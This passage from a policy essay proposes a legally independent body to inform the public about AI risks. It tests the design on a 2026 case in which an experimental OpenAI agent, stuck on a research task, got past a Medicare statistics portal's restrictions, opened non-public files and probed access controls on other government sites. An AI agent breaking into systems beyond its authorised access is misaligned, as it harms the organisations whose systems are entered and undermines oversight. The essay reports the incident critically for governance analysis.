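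But formal independence can affect credibility even when the audience doesn't notice it, by changing what they read. A law barring the secretary from dictating scientific statements, like the one that protects Germany's food risk institute, would have given the CDC's scientists legal grounds to refuse the November rewrite. In Böhm's experiment, the old wording left people of every political affiliation with a more accurate idea of the risk than the new wording did, without their needing to know who had approved it.

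## A design for an AI information body, tried on the Australian Medicare breach

An AI information body would need legal protections like those of Germany's food risk institute. Each protection has a drawback, and a 2026 breach of an Australian government website shows how the protections might work in practice.

Two papers from autumn 2026 help with parts of the design. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, ask who has the authority to stop a dangerous AI project. They propose remedies in three steps. A developer can start by publishing who makes its decisions, without needing anyone's agreement. A contract can then give an outsider the power to stop a project, and a law can make the arrangement last. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss licensed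 expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. All four of these researchers belong to a foundation for AI evaluation, so they have an interest in the field's growth.

### Mandate and leadership

The law should require the body to explain AI risks, the evidence for them and the disagreements among experts, and should bar it from recommending policy. Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar limit for verification organisations. They think such organisations should not decide which risks need regulation, because people could then suspect them of pursuing an ideology.

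This limit will sometimes make the body look evasive. After a serious accident, journalists will ask its director whether the government should ban the system responsible, and the director will have to decline to answer. A developer could also exploit the limit by claiming that an alarming finding amounted to a call for regulation, much as Lorillard tried to exploit the ban on "vilification". The law should therefore define a recommendation narrowly, as urging a government or parliament to adopt or reject a particular rule, so that the body can still advise people to stop using a faulty product. The law should also list the harms the body covers, including discrimination, so that a minister cannot drop one by press release.

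A cross-party committee of parliament could choose the head for a single seven-year term, and only a court could remove the head, for serious misconduct or incapacity. These rules would protect a head the government finds awkward, but they would also protect one who is timid or disorganised, since neither failing is misconduct. A small board with staggered terms would limit the damage a bad head could do, provided the board and not the head decides what to publish.

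### Staff who know the systems

Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether the outsiders who check a developer, even those who work inside its building, are paid by it or answerable to it. Few people who understand the most capable models could stay independent for long, because a developer could usually offer them more money. The regulator would compete for the same people. When Australia announced an AI regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society, Prins Ralson, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?"

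A ban on hiring from developers would deprive the body of too much expertise, so its rules could depend on the job. They could require board members and anyone who signs a finding to have spent two years away from developers and the regulator before starting, and to wait a year, with pay, after leaving before joining either. Engineers could come straight from a developer but would stay off any case about that developer, and the body would publish their past employers and any job offers they were considering. These rules would still put off some good candidates, and a small body that kept its former OpenAI engineers off every OpenAI case might have few people left to work on its most important cases.

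### The right to publish and the right to see reports

The body should be able to publish any finding whenever it chooses. It could give the developer and the regulator five working days to point out factual errors, but neither could change the text. METR had no such protection when it investigated OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to place evaluators inside their companies, and Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing have already arisen about this arrangement.

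The law needs a security exception, because a report might describe a weakness that an attacker could use. If ministers could invoke it, they would soon use it to hide embarrassing information as well. The exception should cover only details that would help someone repeat an attack, and only until the people responsible have fixed the weakness. The body would decide what to withhold, and the intelligence services could ask a judge to overrule it. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a rule for developers' records that would suit the body too. Anything withheld from the public needs a stated reason and period, and the public must always be told that the record exists. A body with this much freedom will eventually release something it should have withheld, and its opponents will hold the mistake against it for years.

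A right to publish is of little use without information. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that independent evaluation now depends on the goodwill of a small group of companies, some of which restrict access to details of their models or give evaluators very little time. The body should receive a copy of every incident report on the day a developer sends it to the regulator. France's High Committee on nuclear transparency already has a right to documents from operators and the regulator.

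Developers will write more guarded reports if they expect a public body to read them, and even more guarded ones if a prosecutor might read them too. The law could reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from using a company's prompt and honest report as evidence against it. Some would reasonably object that this rule would protect companies that have done harm, but investigators could still gather the same facts in other ways.

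### Mistakes and dissent

When the body gets something wrong, it should correct the text as prominently as it published the error, date the correction and leave the old wording visible. If a member of the board or of the team behind a finding disagrees with it, the body should print the disagreement alongside, as the EU requires its food safety authority to do with minority views. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to record whether managers accepted, overrode or ignored an objection, and they would give the objector's name only to the supervisor, so that junior staff can object safely. The body could adopt both rules, although readers will find it hard to weigh an anonymous objection.

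Opponents will quote every correction and every dissent, and undecided people tend to give bad news more weight than good news. A published minority view can also mislead by making a fringe opinion look like half of an even debate, so the body should state how many people hold the view and what evidence they rely on.

### What a levy would raise

A levy of 0.02 per cent on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise about $27 million a year, assuming combined revenue of about $135 billion. That unaudited figure comes from reports by Axios and Reuters in August and September 2026 that relied on unnamed sources. It is a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, so for companies growing this fast it is much higher than their revenue in the last financial year. A levy on the previous year's revenue, like the British gambling levy, would raise much less.

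The sum is about a third of the UK AI Security Institute's estimated budget. If half went on staff at an average of $250,000 each, the body could employ 54 people. It could not afford to repeat a developer's own investigations. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day on reviewing its agents' past conduct, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. At that rate, a year's levy would pay for less than eight weeks of the work.

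Kalkar and colleagues want to separate who pays for an evaluation from who carries it out, and they treat collecting the money and distributing it as separate tasks. A levy does this for an information body, but it is still fragile if only two companies pay it. On the reported figures each company would supply roughly half, so the body would lose about half its income if one collapsed, moved its sales out of the levy's reach, or refused to pay while challenging the levy in court. Two companies can also agree on a joint campaign for repeal more easily than hundreds of firms in a larger industry could.

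The body would also have a financial interest in the success of the companies it reports on. If it found a serious fault in OpenAI's products and customers moved to a developer that did not pay the levy, its income would fall, much as the American anti-smoking foundation's did.

Adding Google, Microsoft, Meta and the large Chinese developers would spread the risk, although someone would have to decide how much of Google's revenue comes from AI. A law could also fix the total, adjust it for inflation and divide it among all developers above a certain size, so that if one left, the others would pay more. If there were only two payers and one left, the other's bill would double, and it would probably sue. The body could also protect itself by saving until it held two years' income, or $54 million.

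Another difficulty with a national levy is that a government can easily tax only sales in its own country. Suppose Australians accounted for 2 per cent of the two companies' revenue, an invented figure. A levy of 0.02 per cent would then raise $540,000 a year, enough to employ two or three people. To raise $27 million, Australia would have to charge 1 per cent, close to what Britain charges online gambling companies. Several countries could share a body and its cost, but they would have to agree on who appoints its board.

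### The agent in the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency that runs it, Services Australia, had a website where researchers could look up statistics. In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. In a statement quoted by IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had trouble finding the figures, got past the site's restrictions and opened non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

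Most of these dates come from emails and text messages that the government released to Parliament. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, in the Australian Computer Society's Information Age, sets out these messages.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens non-public files on the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date |
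| 1 September | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, meets the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | The Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
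| 28 September | OpenAI apologises and gives a fuller account |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | The government announces plans for an AI safety regulator |
| 23 November | The government releases the emails and text messages |

The public therefore first heard of the breach from a politician, Albanese, at a press conference in New York, where he was attending the UN General Assembly (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)). That was two weeks after OpenAI told his government about the breach and about six weeks after OpenAI found out about it.

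Every organisation that knew earlier had some reason to keep quiet. OpenAI had sent its notice to an address that Services Australia uses to collect tip-offs about security flaws, and staff checked it once a day. According to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, a Romanian report based on Guardian Australia's coverage, critics also asked why the company had not raised the matter when Altman and Marles met nine days earlier. OpenAI blamed the delay on "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

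Services Australia had failed to notice the intrusion, and auditors found that between 2019 and 2025 it had processed only 27 per cent of its confirmed data breaches within the required time (IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work*). On 18 September its security chief, Garrett McDonald, texted the minister's office that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. The released messages also show that the minister's staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach first. The government wants investment from AI companies, and OpenAI is involved in building a very large data centre outside Sydney.

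Australia's AI Safety Institute was the official body best placed to explain the breach. It has A$30 million in funding, advises the government and has no legal powers, according to IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*. Its first publication was a study of the risks of AI agents. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered the study on 12 August, and OpenAI had recorded the breach by that day. The institute learned of the breach only on 19 September, after one of the minister's staff asked Services Australia whether anyone had involved the institute, adding "we will get asked when they were advised".

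### What stayed in dispute

The parties changed or contradicted their accounts on several points, the most important being whether the agent had obtained credentials, the passwords or keys that let someone into a system. OpenAI wrote in an email on 10 September that its review had found no evidence of this, but its statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Between those dates, a briefing for the minister said there was "currently no evidence" that anyone had accessed credentials, in a sentence that closely follows OpenAI's email. Officials sent the briefing while Services Australia was still checking its own logs. As when BfR repeated passages from Monsanto's dossier, a public authority had passed on a company's account.

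Ministers and OpenAI also differed about other websites. In September Marles said the agents' contacts with three more sites appeared "entirely normal" and had involved only public information, and he called the impact of the whole incident "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Four days later OpenAI disclosed that its agents had received internal logs from a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, and had tried and failed to get past access controls at the national health statistics institute. OpenAI was unsure whether its agents should have had access to some of the data they took from a Victorian health agency, because that depended on the agency's policies. OpenAI later added a New South Wales fire history service to the list of sites its agents had contacted, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian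 government*.

Nobody has settled whether OpenAI broke the law. In late September, government sources thought the company probably had not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian report based on reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. It was still unclear on 10 November, according to América TeVé's *Australia introducirá un regulador de seguridad de IA tras brecha de OpenAI*.

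### What the body could have published, date by date

In June an information body with a right to see incident reports would still have had nothing to publish, because nobody had noticed the breach. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed with members of the inquiry that Services Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email. But once the attack on Hugging Face became public in July, the body could have asked every large developer whether its agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests, and published the replies and refusals. A company that had just answered that question might have been more reluctant to withhold a discovery in August.

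OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, but Australia had no rule requiring AI developers to report such incidents. With such a rule, the body could have disclosed that one of OpenAI's agents had entered a government statistics service without authorisation. It would have been right to withhold the name of the service while the weakness remained open, and to set a date for releasing it. But Australians would then have spent several weeks wondering which government website was involved, and many would have guessed something worse than a collection of statistics. The body would also have had to warn Services Australia first, presumably by telephone. Services Australia could then have closed the portal a month sooner, which would have done more good than the notice.

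Without such a rule, the body could not have published a full statement before 16 September, the day after Services Australia took the portal offline. It could have explained that the portal held statistics, not patients' records, and that people did not need to do anything. It could also have said that the assurance about credentials came from OpenAI alone and that the agency was still checking. McDonald's plan for mutual consent would not have prevented this statement, because an agreement between OpenAI and Services Australia cannot bind a third body with its own legal right to publish. The agency might have invoked the security exception for the other websites, which investigators had not yet examined, and the body should probably have accepted that for a few days.

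But in practice the body would not have known about the breach. Services Australia told the signals agency on 15 September and the minister's advisers two days later, and had no duty to tell an independent organisation anything.

A statement on 16 September would have reached the public only eight days before Albanese did, and nobody's medical records seem to have been at risk. The greater benefit would have been a public source that separated what investigators had checked from what OpenAI had told them. On 24 September the body could have pointed out that Marles gave his reassurance about the other websites before the investigation into them had finished.

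The statement of 28 September would have tested the body's procedures. If the body had accurately reported OpenAI's denial about credentials and attributed it to the company, it would only have had to add that the company had changed its account. If it had adopted the denial as its own finding, as the ministerial briefing very nearly did, it would have had to publish a prominent correction. Minority views would have been useful on the Victorian data, because competent people could disagree about whether an agent that collects badly protected statistics has broken in or merely found them.

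Members of the parliamentary inquiry could question OpenAI on 6 October, but the body could not have compelled anyone to answer. The body could have given them a list of what remained unexplained, including when OpenAI realised that credentials were involved and who chose the tip-off address. Rosenbacke and colleagues would ask for that person's name. Kwon, in explaining the delay, spoke only of what "we" had wanted to know before contacting anyone. He apologised and told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear.

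In November the government published 18 recommendations from its review of the breach but not the full report, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). Marles nevertheless cited the unpublished report as grounds for "an enormous sense of confidence" in the government's cyber security. Citizens cannot check whether he is right, and they know that the portal's operator missed the intrusion for almost three months. A right to see only developers' incident reports would not have given the body this document, so the law should also cover official reviews of incidents. The body could then have published whatever would not help attackers, or at least stated what kind of material was being withheld and for how long.

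Australians learned of McDonald's text message two months after he sent it, because a senator, Fatima Payman, had asked for the documents.

### What Australia's regulator would change

On 10 November the government announced that a new regulator would enforce mandatory safety rules on frontier AI developers that want to operate in Australia. The developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation of their models and quickly notify the government of incidents, with "significant penalties" for breaking the rules (Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026)). The law firm noted that the government had published no draft bill, start date or threshold for deciding which companies the rules would cover.

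Such a rule would have dealt with OpenAI's delay of about a month between finding the breach and reporting it. OpenAI has since alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours (The News International's *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks*), and it told the inquiry that it supports mandatory reporting. A legal deadline would still apply after public attention had moved on. But the rule would not have shortened the nearly eight weeks OpenAI took to notice what its agent had done, unless the required security controls included monitoring that caught such behaviour at the time. It is also unclear whether the rules would cover an experimental model never released in Australia.

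The plan does much less about the two weeks when the government knew and the public did not. Under the proposals, developers would notify the government, but nothing announced so far would require anyone to tell the public. The AI Safety Institute would evaluate models and advise the regulator, but it would remain inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The regulator would also come to have a record to defend, like the one in the invented case of the misdirected letters.

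The plan could also make companies less frank. The review recommended that the government consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, describes the offence as applying where a company does not take reasonable steps. The review also recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses, but Piper Alderman noted that the announcement did not mention limits on how the government could use the reports. If Parliament creates the offence without those limits, developers' lawyers will probably keep the reports short.

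The government has yet to publish its bill, so Parliament could still add an information body or give some of that body's powers to the AI Safety Institute. The simplest useful change would be a clause requiring the regulator to send the institute every incident notice on the day it arrives. The clause would also give the institute the right to publish a summary after a fixed number of days, rather than leaving ministers to decide when Australians hear about the next breach.
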